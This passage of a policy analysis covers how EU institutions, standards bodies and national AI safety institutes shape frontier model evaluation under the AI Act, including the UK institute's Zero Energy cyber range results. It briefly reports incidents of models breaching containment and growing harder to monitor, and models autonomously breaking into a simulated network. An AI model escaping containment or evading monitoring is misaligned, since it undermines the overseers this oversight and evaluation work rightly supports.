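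The quotas exclude less expertise than one would expect from these numbers, because they are based on nationality, not place of work. Marius Hobbhahn fills a German place but co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. Hjalmar Wijk is Swedish but led the work on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, at METR in California. Conversely, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who all have ties to the German institute but count as non-Europeans.

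### How many members have built evaluations

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, risk assessment, the security of providers' own systems and the measurement of computing power. Someone could therefore join the panel without any experience of testing models.

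The member list gives only names and nationalities, but matching the names to published research shows that at least 15 members have designed or co-written an evaluation of language models. Besides Hobbhahn and Wijk, they include Mantas Mazeika (HarmBench, which measures how well models resist harmful requests), Andriushchenko (AgentHarm, which does the same for AI agents), Jacob Hilton (TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods) and Dan Saattrup Smart (EuroEval, which covers European languages). José Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career studying how to measure machine intelligence.

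Ten of the 15 are among the 49 Europeans and five are among the 11 others. These numbers are small, and the true totals may be higher, but they suggest that a panel with a larger share of non-Europeans would have included more people who build tests.

A quarter of the panel is still plenty to write a good opinion on methods, but the group's expertise is uneven across dangers. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu work on biosecurity, while most of the 15 are known for tests of reasoning, software skills, deception or resistance to misuse. Few people outside the companies, government institutes and a handful of independent evaluators have spent weeks testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which is different work from publishing a benchmark. The panel's conflict rules exclude anyone who currently does such testing as a company's employee.

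### Ties to providers and to the Commission

During their term, members may not work for a provider of any AI system or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A professor who advises a maker of hospital AI software might therefore have to choose between the contract and the panel.

The call applied the same bar at the time of application but not before it, so someone could leave an AI company one week and apply the next. Hilton and another member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. The rule seems a reasonable trade-off, since former employees know how a company tests its models and what it tends to leave out of its reports, though that knowledge goes out of date within a year or two.

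Applicants had to disclose more than the interests that would bar them from the panel. They declared jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research support from the previous five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close family. The Commission must publish members' declarations, so a provider or a journalist can check them.

The rules are less clear about contracts held by a member's employer. A member may have no personal contract with OpenAI but work for an independent evaluator that has a large one. The declaration form covers support to the applicant's "research entity", so the member would have to disclose at least some of that money. But the bar mentions only the expert's own employment and contracts. Applying it to employers' contracts would exclude some of the most experienced testers from the panel, while not applying it would let members advise on methods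 that their employers sell.

The panel is also close to the Commission, which selects the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and assigns the work. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Alessandro Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser, was still on the member list in early November. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and they may start work on their own initiative. But the Commission pays only for tasks that the Office has requested, so members would not be paid for writing an opinion that the Office didn't want.

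Three members, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, also helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. They know better than most what "at least state-of-the-art" was meant to require, but they would be interpreting their own text, and a provider that disliked the result might object on those grounds.

### What the panel can do and how it votes

None of the panel's powers lets it approve a method, reject a provider's test or impose a duty on anyone.

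| Power | Who has to agree | Who decides what follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion on evaluation methods | Set by the panel's rules of procedure | The AI Office decides whether to use it |
| Request for information from a provider | The member leading the task and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60) | The AI Office, within two weeks |
| Qualified alert about a model | A simple majority of the panel (31 of 60) | The AI Office, within two weeks |
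| Members' part in an Article 92 evaluation | No vote by the panel | The Commission appoints individual members |

The panel can influence the state of the art most directly by issuing an opinion on methods. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. The rules of procedure may also provide for a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects. An opinion could therefore be issued in the panel's name even if three people wrote it and most of the others never discussed it. Specialists will give more weight to an opinion that records who took part and where they disagreed.

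The secretariat must publish opinions without undue delay, except where this would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". If three members ask for it, the panel can hold a hearing with outsiders before writing an opinion, and the secretariat publishes the conclusions. A hearing would let providers and their critics object to a proposed method before the panel endorsed it.

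Good advice on methods may also depend on documents that only providers have. Suppose the rapporteur wanted to compare the records in which providers explain their choice of evaluations. The rapporteur would first need the support of 20 members, and would then have to show the Office that the task was impossible without the documents and that the request went no further than necessary. If the Office agreed, the Commission would send the request to the providers. Only the rapporteur and the contributors could read the answers, and only for a limited time, so the other members would have to trust their account.

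Qualified alerts are the panel's strongest power. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for being classified as having systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) notes that an alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider then has to evaluate the model under Article 55.

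To issue an alert over a weak evaluation, the panel would have to connect the weakness to a danger. For example, it could show that a model that failed a provider's hacking test passes the same test once it can keep its reasoning. Panel members could gather this evidence themselves if the model is publicly available, since an alert may include information the panel has collected on its own initiative.

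The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers, and recitals don't override the articles they introduce. The Office can close an alert, and the implementing regulation doesn't require it to give the panel its reasons, although it must do so when it refuses a request for information. Thirty-one experts could therefore warn that a provider had badly underestimated its model and get no explanation if the Office took no action.

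The European Commission's text of Article 92 names a qualified alert as a particular reason for the Office to evaluate a model. If the Office does so, the Commission can appoint panel members to do the testing. They would have far better access than they could get as academics, but they would work for the Commission as individuals, and their results would not be the panel's opinion. If the appointment could compromise a member's current task on the panel, the Commission must reassign that task. A tester who found that a method worked badly might therefore be unable to help write the advice on it.

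### Seventeen months from the call to a discussion of scope

The Commission invited applications on 16 June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and closed the call on 14 September. It announced the 60 appointments eight and a half months later, on 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

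The panel's first known contribution to enforcement followed a special meeting on 9 October. The meeting covered incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor how models reason, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors. On the same day, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen called Europe's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

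After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission hasn't published which questions came from the panel, so it's hard to judge how much the experts improved the requests.

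In November, the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduced the panel to the other bodies set up under the Act, including the member states' representatives at a meeting described in the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The panel first met in person on 23 November. The Office explained where it needed scientific input, and members could propose their own topics. That afternoon, members scoped the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

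More than 17 months after the call for experts, the panel was still deciding what its work on evaluations should cover, and nearly a quarter of its members' first term had passed. In those 17 months, a provider on the Code's six-month cycle could have gone through almost three rounds of updates to its model report.

Most of the delay came from recruitment, which the Commission won't have to repeat in full if it renews members' terms. The work on the incidents shows the panel can contribute to an ongoing case within weeks, but drafting questions is much quicker than agreeing on how to test a model for virology skills. A reasonable test of the panel's speed will be whether it publishes an opinion on a specific evaluation method before the summer of 2027, when the first review of the Code is due.

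The Office also has to turn the advice into guidance or decisions. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff in July, so the panel has more members than the unit. If all five areas of work produced detailed opinions at once, the unit might struggle to use them.

### When the Commission would have to answer an opinion

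EU case law can give expert advice more force than the word "advise" suggests. The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that Pfizer was the drug's only producer in the world. Denmark had banned it, fearing that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. In July 1998, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish evidence showed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council withdrew the authorisation that December.

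Pfizer argued that the Council had misjudged the risk and ignored its own experts. On 11 September 2002, the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, ruled that the Council could depart from the committee's opinion. The judges reasoned that scientists have expertise but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility, so they can't take the decision themselves.

But an institution that disagrees with the opinion must answer it point by point where their findings differ, with reasons of at least the same scientific standard. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or other evidence of at least equal weight, as well as the parts of the original opinion that it accepts. The Council met this requirement, partly by drawing on a Danish experiment with live rats and on reports from other expert bodies. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according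 to the summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

The same reasoning should apply to the Scientific Panel when it has given an opinion on the point in dispute. The judges wanted scientific advice to rest on excellence, independence and transparency, and the panel's rules are designed to secure all three. If the panel had published an opinion that a neutral harness is good enough for testing hacking ability, and the Commission then fined a provider for using one, the provider would cite the opinion in court. The Commission would need evidence of similar quality, such as its own runs of the model in both set-ups. That evidence might be easy to produce if methods had advanced since the panel wrote its opinion.

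*Pfizer* is much less useful to a provider if the panel has given no opinion. Article 92 requires the Office to consult the AI Board before evaluating a model, but not the panel. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided on the same day as *Pfizer* and about another antibiotic, the Court of First Instance held that the institutions could act without their scientific committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity. A provider could try to extend that rule to AI. The Commission would probably reply that the Act gives it other sources of expertise, including its own staff and the experts it appoints to run evaluations.

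*Pfizer* also fits some questions about testing better than others. Whether a harness hides a model's abilities is a scientific question, and the Commission would need scientific grounds to contradict the panel on it. How much money and time a provider must spend on elicitation before it can trust a low score is partly a question of how much risk the public should bear. The judges' remarks about political responsibility favour the Commission on that question. The panel's advice would be harder to set aside if the panel first reported what each method finds and how much money and time it takes, and then separately recommended how much testing to require.

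Because court review is one-sided, *Pfizer* would rarely help if the panel called a test inadequate and the Commission accepted the test anyway. The panel's best protection against being ignored is then the duty to publish its opinions, which would at least let other specialists ask the Commission for its reasons.

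## Standards bodies

The Commission may depart from the Scientific Panel's advice if it gives good enough reasons. It would have less freedom to depart from a harmonised standard. This is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act, a provider who follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A harmonised standard for model evaluations would be the closest thing in EU law to an official list of acceptable methods, but the Commission hasn't requested one.

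### The making of EN 18286

Only one standard, EN 18286, has so far completed the process for the AI Act. It covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act treats these systems as a separate category from general-purpose models.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, to write standards for high-risk AI. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for these standards, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission amended its request in June 2025 to fit the final text of the AI Act.

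JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts apply to join it through their national standards body. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't draft or vote.

The national bodies open a completed draft to public comment, a stage called the Enquiry, and then hold a Formal Vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced in October that the Enquiry on EN 18286 was about to open. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 11 June 2026 as the date the approval stage closed.

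The Commission then assesses the finished text against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The requirements must fit the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and rely on reproducible tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The October date is almost 41 months after the original request, even though industry has decades of experience with quality management.

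Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object that a standard doesn't satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption gives a provider

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but doing so shifts the burden to public authorities to prove that the provider did not comply. The Code offers much less, since by its own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

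The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

The difference would matter in a dispute like the one over ARC-AGI-3. Suppose a harmonised standard had prescribed a harness that discards the model's reasoning after every action, and a provider had used it to test for hacking ability. The provider would be presumed to have tested properly even after researchers showed that another set-up revealed far more ability. The Commission would have to rebut the presumption or reconsider its citation of the standard. Under the Code, it can simply ask the provider why it didn't use the better set-up.

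A presumption of conformity is only as reliable as the evaluation method in the standard behind it. A harmonised standard with a weak method would be worse than no standard, because providers who followed it would be presumed to comply with the law.

### Common specifications

If the standards bodies don't produce the standards, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself. These rules, called common specifications, carry the same presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

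Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced something inadequate. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable time. This power covers the duties of general-purpose model providers, including those in Article 55, but the Commission can't yet use it for model evaluations because it has never requested a standard for them.

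The European Commission has also been reluctant to adopt common specifications where it might have grounds to. By February 2026, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines for the high-risk standards, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that month that it was not planning any. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

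Common specifications could be faster than standards, since they don't need consensus among industry experts. But the Commission would have to choose the methods itself, relying on the AI Office's small safety unit.

### Nothing requested for general-purpose models

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated on 21 October 2026, confirms that the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. All ten subjects in the existing request concern high-risk systems. Some, such as accuracy and robustness, involve testing, but testing whether a recruitment tool is accurate is a different task from testing whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

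Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was delaying the standards so that it could first test the Code in practice, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. Waiting is reasonable if the alternative is to write standards around methods that nobody has tried under the Act. The Omnibus has meanwhile added to the queue by requiring the Commission to request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act's high-risk rules and other EU product laws.

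International standards have come somewhat closer to frontier AI evaluation. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC, published a technical specification in 2022 for measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things (ISO/IEC TS 4213). Its series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, applies software testing practices to AI systems, and the committee has also worked on parts covering red-teaming and the assessment of systems that generate text. These documents deal with AI systems in general, and none is a protocol for drawing out a frontier model's dangerous capabilities.

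CEN can adopt ISO standards as European ones, and the Code allows signatories to rely on international standards in some cases, so providers could end up using SC 42's work without a new European draft. But an international standard doesn't necessarily fit EU law. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules and rejected it. The standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in what the management system was for, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286.

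### How late the high-risk standards are

The high-risk standards provide the best available evidence of how long JTC 21 takes.

| Milestone | Original date | Current position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery of the standards | April 2025 | Extended to August 2025, then a target of the last quarter of 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
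| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even if JTC 21 meets its latest target, most of the standards will be about a year and a half late. Only EN 18286 was in force in October, according to the European Parliament's briefing updated that month. EU legislators cited the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

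In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC took emergency measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and they decided to skip the Formal Vote on any draft that passed the Enquiry. JTC 21 would then address the comments on that draft in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but if an outsider finds a serious flaw during the Enquiry, the standard may go into use before the flaw is fixed.

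A single standard on frontier AI evaluation might take less time than JTC 21's standards, because the committee had to cover ten subjects at once for a new law whose text was still changing. But frontier evaluation is a less mature subject than quality management or risk management, two of those ten, and that could slow the work.

### Can a standard record a forefront?

The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that legislators expected technical experts to write standards that specify state-of-the-art methods, and to update the standards when the state of the art changed.

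This arrangement suits a technology that changes more slowly than its standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. If the Commission requested an evaluation standard in January 2027, it would come out in early 2031 at the new average, or early 2033 at the present one. OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly in two months. A signatory would normally update its model report eight times in four years.

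Standards bodies are slow, and they also need consensus. EN 45020, the European standard that defines the vocabulary of standardisation, describes consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. Providers are plainly an important interest. If a new elicitation technique found more dangerous capabilities but cost ten times as much to run, providers could oppose requiring it in good faith, and the drafters would have to weaken the requirement or wait. The resulting standard contains what most participants already accept, which belongs on the lowest rung of the Kalkar ladder.

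The same vocabulary defines the state of the art as based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". In the Code, the term means the forefront, which a finding has usually left by the time specialists consolidate it. A standard could therefore reflect the state of the art in JTC 21's sense but not in the Code's. The European Commission conflates the two senses when it praises standardisation for producing specifications that reflect both the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society.

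A standard could still raise the minimum. If every serious tester now agrees that a hacking test should retain the model's reasoning, putting that in a standard would stop a careless provider from omitting it. The Commission could treat the standard as evidence of what everyone should already have been doing, and still ask whether the provider should have done more.

### Standardising the parts that change slowly

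Defenders of standards can accept most of this and reply that a standard could specify how testers report results, handle statistics and prove their competence without prescribing a best method.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires competent staff, suitable equipment, records and an estimate of measurement uncertainty. A laboratory may use a method it invented if it validates the method first. The standard covers tests as different as those on blood and concrete, and was last fully revised in 2017.

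Statistics would be the easiest part to carry over. Suppose a model solves 35 of 50 independent hacking tasks, or 70%. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 50, about 6.5 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 57% to 83%. If the provider's danger threshold is 80%, the test hasn't shown that the model is below it. A standard could require providers to publish the interval and treat a result like this as inconclusive, and the same rule would also apply to next year's models.

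But the interval covers only the chance variation from sampling tasks like these, not the effect of a poor harness. With enough tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's first, low score would have had a narrow interval, which would have made an under-elicited result look more reliable than it was.

A reporting standard could require testers to state whether the model kept its reasoning between requests, how much computing time it had, which tools it could use, how many attempts it made and whether refusals counted as failures. A reader who saw that a harness had discarded the reasoning would know to distrust a low score. A common format would also make it much easier for the AI Office to compare the records that providers keep under Measure 10.1.

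Competence is harder to put into a harmonised standard. Under the checklist that the Commission uses to assess standards, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of a company. There are exceptions, such as EN 18286, which regulates how a company organises itself, but in that case the Act requires a quality management system. Article 55 requires evaluations but doesn't specify who carries them out. The Commission would probably have to frame its request for a competence standard in terms of the quality of the evaluation.

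Leaving methods open also conflicts with the checklist's requirement that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices. A clause telling providers to use "appropriate elicitation" would let them choose arbitrarily. To make the clause precise enough to meet the requirement, the drafters would have to name methods after all.

The reply therefore justifies writing standards, but it doesn't show that they can establish the state of the art. A provider's presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. A provider that followed a standard on reporting and statistics would be presumed to have met any duties on those points, but would still have to defend its choice of harness.

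The Commission's October proposal might narrow this gap. According to The Brussels Times, it would permit wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system and let other standards organisations contribute. A slow European standard could then set the statistical rules, while a faster outside document described current methods. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to the proposal, and somebody would still have to choose the outside document.

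### Who sits on JTC 21

Nobody outside the committee can check exactly who writes its standards. The Commission has no official statistics on members' affiliations, and the membership list on the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Two counts of JTC 21's membership differ on whether business representatives are the majority. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of 143 members represented companies or consultancies, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. It also counted 23 academics (16%) and 13 civil society representatives (9%). The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

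Much of the difference may come from who counts as independent. A self-employed consultant with corporate clients could call himself independent in the questionnaire, while the campaigners would count him with the consultancies. The questionnaire results are hard to check because they are on a platform that requires a login. Neither count measures influence, and a company that pays an engineer to attend every meeting will shape a draft more than a professor who attends two a year.

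Cost is the main obstacle to taking part for people without an employer to support them. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the work, its expense, the governance of standards bodies and a lack of standardisation skills all hinder participation by societal organisations. Academics also gain little for their careers from years of drafting, because the resulting document does not name its authors.

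Public money covers some of the gap. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, though these grants cover standards of every kind. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and an association of small businesses leads the group responsible for EN 18286. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, an average of a little under €8,000 each. That would pay for travel and some of an expert's time, but not for years of drafting.

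Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because this would exclude AI providers' staff and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. That concern is reasonable, since few others know how to test these models. But the Scientific Panel excludes anyone who works for a provider, so the Commission would receive advice from people who don't currently work in the industry and a standard on the same methods written partly by people who do.

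### Two rulings from the Court of Justice

Private associations write harmonised standards, but the Court of Justice treats the standards as part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, a builder blamed pyrite in a supplier's rock fill for cracks in a Dublin youth centre, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that it had the power to do so, because the Commission requests and monitors harmonised standards and their citation in the Official Journal gives them legal effects.

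If a harmonised standard required "sufficient" elicitation, the Court of Justice could therefore make the final decision on what that meant. The ruling also makes the Commission answerable for a text it didn't write. The Commission accepts that it must monitor drafting in detail and check the result, but says it can't interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets its legal aims.

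The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), concerned public access to standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that affects them. Standards bodies still sell their texts, and DIN (2026) lists the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80.

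The Court ruled only on finished standards. The Commission reads the judgment as leaving drafts, minutes and agendas confidential, and argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the judges took no position on those documents. On 27 November, the Ombudsman called for more openness in the drafting (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, a virologist could read a finished evaluation standard for free but couldn't find out who had argued for a weaker test, or why.

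Free access also creates a problem specific to AI evaluations. Once test questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then pass from memory, whereas a toy-safety test works just as well after every manufacturer has read it. The EU's access rules have an exception for public security, which might protect questions about weapons but probably not an ordinary set of programming tasks. Drafters would have good reason to keep test material out of any standard and leave it with the organisations that run the tests.

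## National AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models, often before release, and develop better testing methods. They already keep private tests for this purpose. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works in the country where most frontier developers are based. Neither has any power under the EU AI Act. Their influence on the state of the art depends on how good their tests are and on whether companies let them test the newest models.

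### Staff, money and legal basis

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in November 2023. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not a regulator. In 2025 its website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people. Companies give the institute their models voluntarily.

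CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The department set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order by President Biden. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a small fraction of the British budget. Miles Brundage, a member of the EU's Scientific Panel, thinks the British institute still has more overall capacity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

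The American institute also tests models by agreement, and signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. But it is part of the Department of Commerce, which runs US export controls and so gives companies a stronger reason to cooperate than a British ministry can.

### Inspect and the published guidance

The British institute's most widely used product is Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, released in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the results. The software also logs what the model did at each step. METR, an independent evaluator, and Epoch AI, a research group, voluntarily run evaluations with Inspect, which is good evidence that the institute has authority to coordinate.

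In a dispute like the one over ARC-AGI-3, two testers who got different scores could compare their Inspect solvers and logs to find out whether one set-up had discarded the model's reasoning. They would still have to decide which set-up to prefer, because Inspect can run both weak and strong harnesses.

Both institutes also publish guidance. In July 2025 the British institute released a protocol for elicitation experiments, which helps testers find out whether a new technique draws out more of a model's ability or only suits the tasks they tuned it on. NIST has published draft guidelines on managing the risk of misuse of powerful models, and in January 2026 it added a draft on automated benchmarks. It invites public comment on its drafts, so companies and academics can object before they are final. Both countries' guidance is voluntary.

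### A network with no planted way in

The British institute's main contribution to cybersecurity testing is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute began building its own ranges because the public hacking puzzles it had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. The puzzles also gave little idea of how a model would cope with defensive monitoring.

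One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute warned the network was an easier target than a real one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

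Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range to date, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a route into the network, but Zero Energy has no such route. According to the institute's report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a way in by itself.

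The institute published the results on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

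The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models therefore had fewer ways in but also less to search.

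The institute also made a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. The next version of the range will test the intended and actual starting points separately.

A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost much less than ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle games. Most of Zero Energy's expense came from the five months spent designing it, which also make it hard to replace. The AI Office could easily afford hundreds of runs on a network like this, but its safety unit would struggle to build one for each kind of danger.

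### Why the result is credible, and who could repeat it

A success on a test like this is much easier to trust than a failure, because once a model has broken in, nobody can object that the testers didn't try hard enough. A critic could still argue that the network was too easy or that the testers gave the model too much help. The use of outside designers and reviewers partly addresses the first objection, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures partly address both. If it had the same head start as the other two models, its failures show that the configuration error alone wasn't enough to break into the network.

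The runs are few but enough to support a claim about this network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, so we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate there is above about 78%, because a model with a 78% chance would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would hardly change the conclusions. But the institute tested only one network, and more runs on it wouldn't show how the models would do on another.

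Irregular, a private company that evaluates models' hacking skills, also found a large jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, using different tasks. It worked with OpenAI on a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34.

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence because, as the institute acknowledges, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompts. The institute also describes the results for the two Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling". In its earlier study of older models on its ranges, published in March 2026, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off.

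The institute also had little time. It tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four working days, from 10 to 13 November, while the Code's guide for most evaluations is at least 20. Four days were enough to show that the model could break in, but if it had failed, so short a test would have been a poor basis for calling it safe.

Few outsiders could repeat the test, because they would need both the models without safeguards and the network, which the institute has good reason to keep out of models' training data. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves a version with fewer cyber refusals for approved security users, whom it monitors. Another safety institute, or the AI Office, could rerun the test if the British institute shared the network and the company supplied the model. Until someone does, outsiders have to rely on the institute's account, which is easier to trust because the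 institute was open about the configuration error.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI classifies its models by how dangerous they could be, and "Critical" is the top level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that the model was at this level. On 17 November it published a document that rated its new model, GPT-6.2, Critical.

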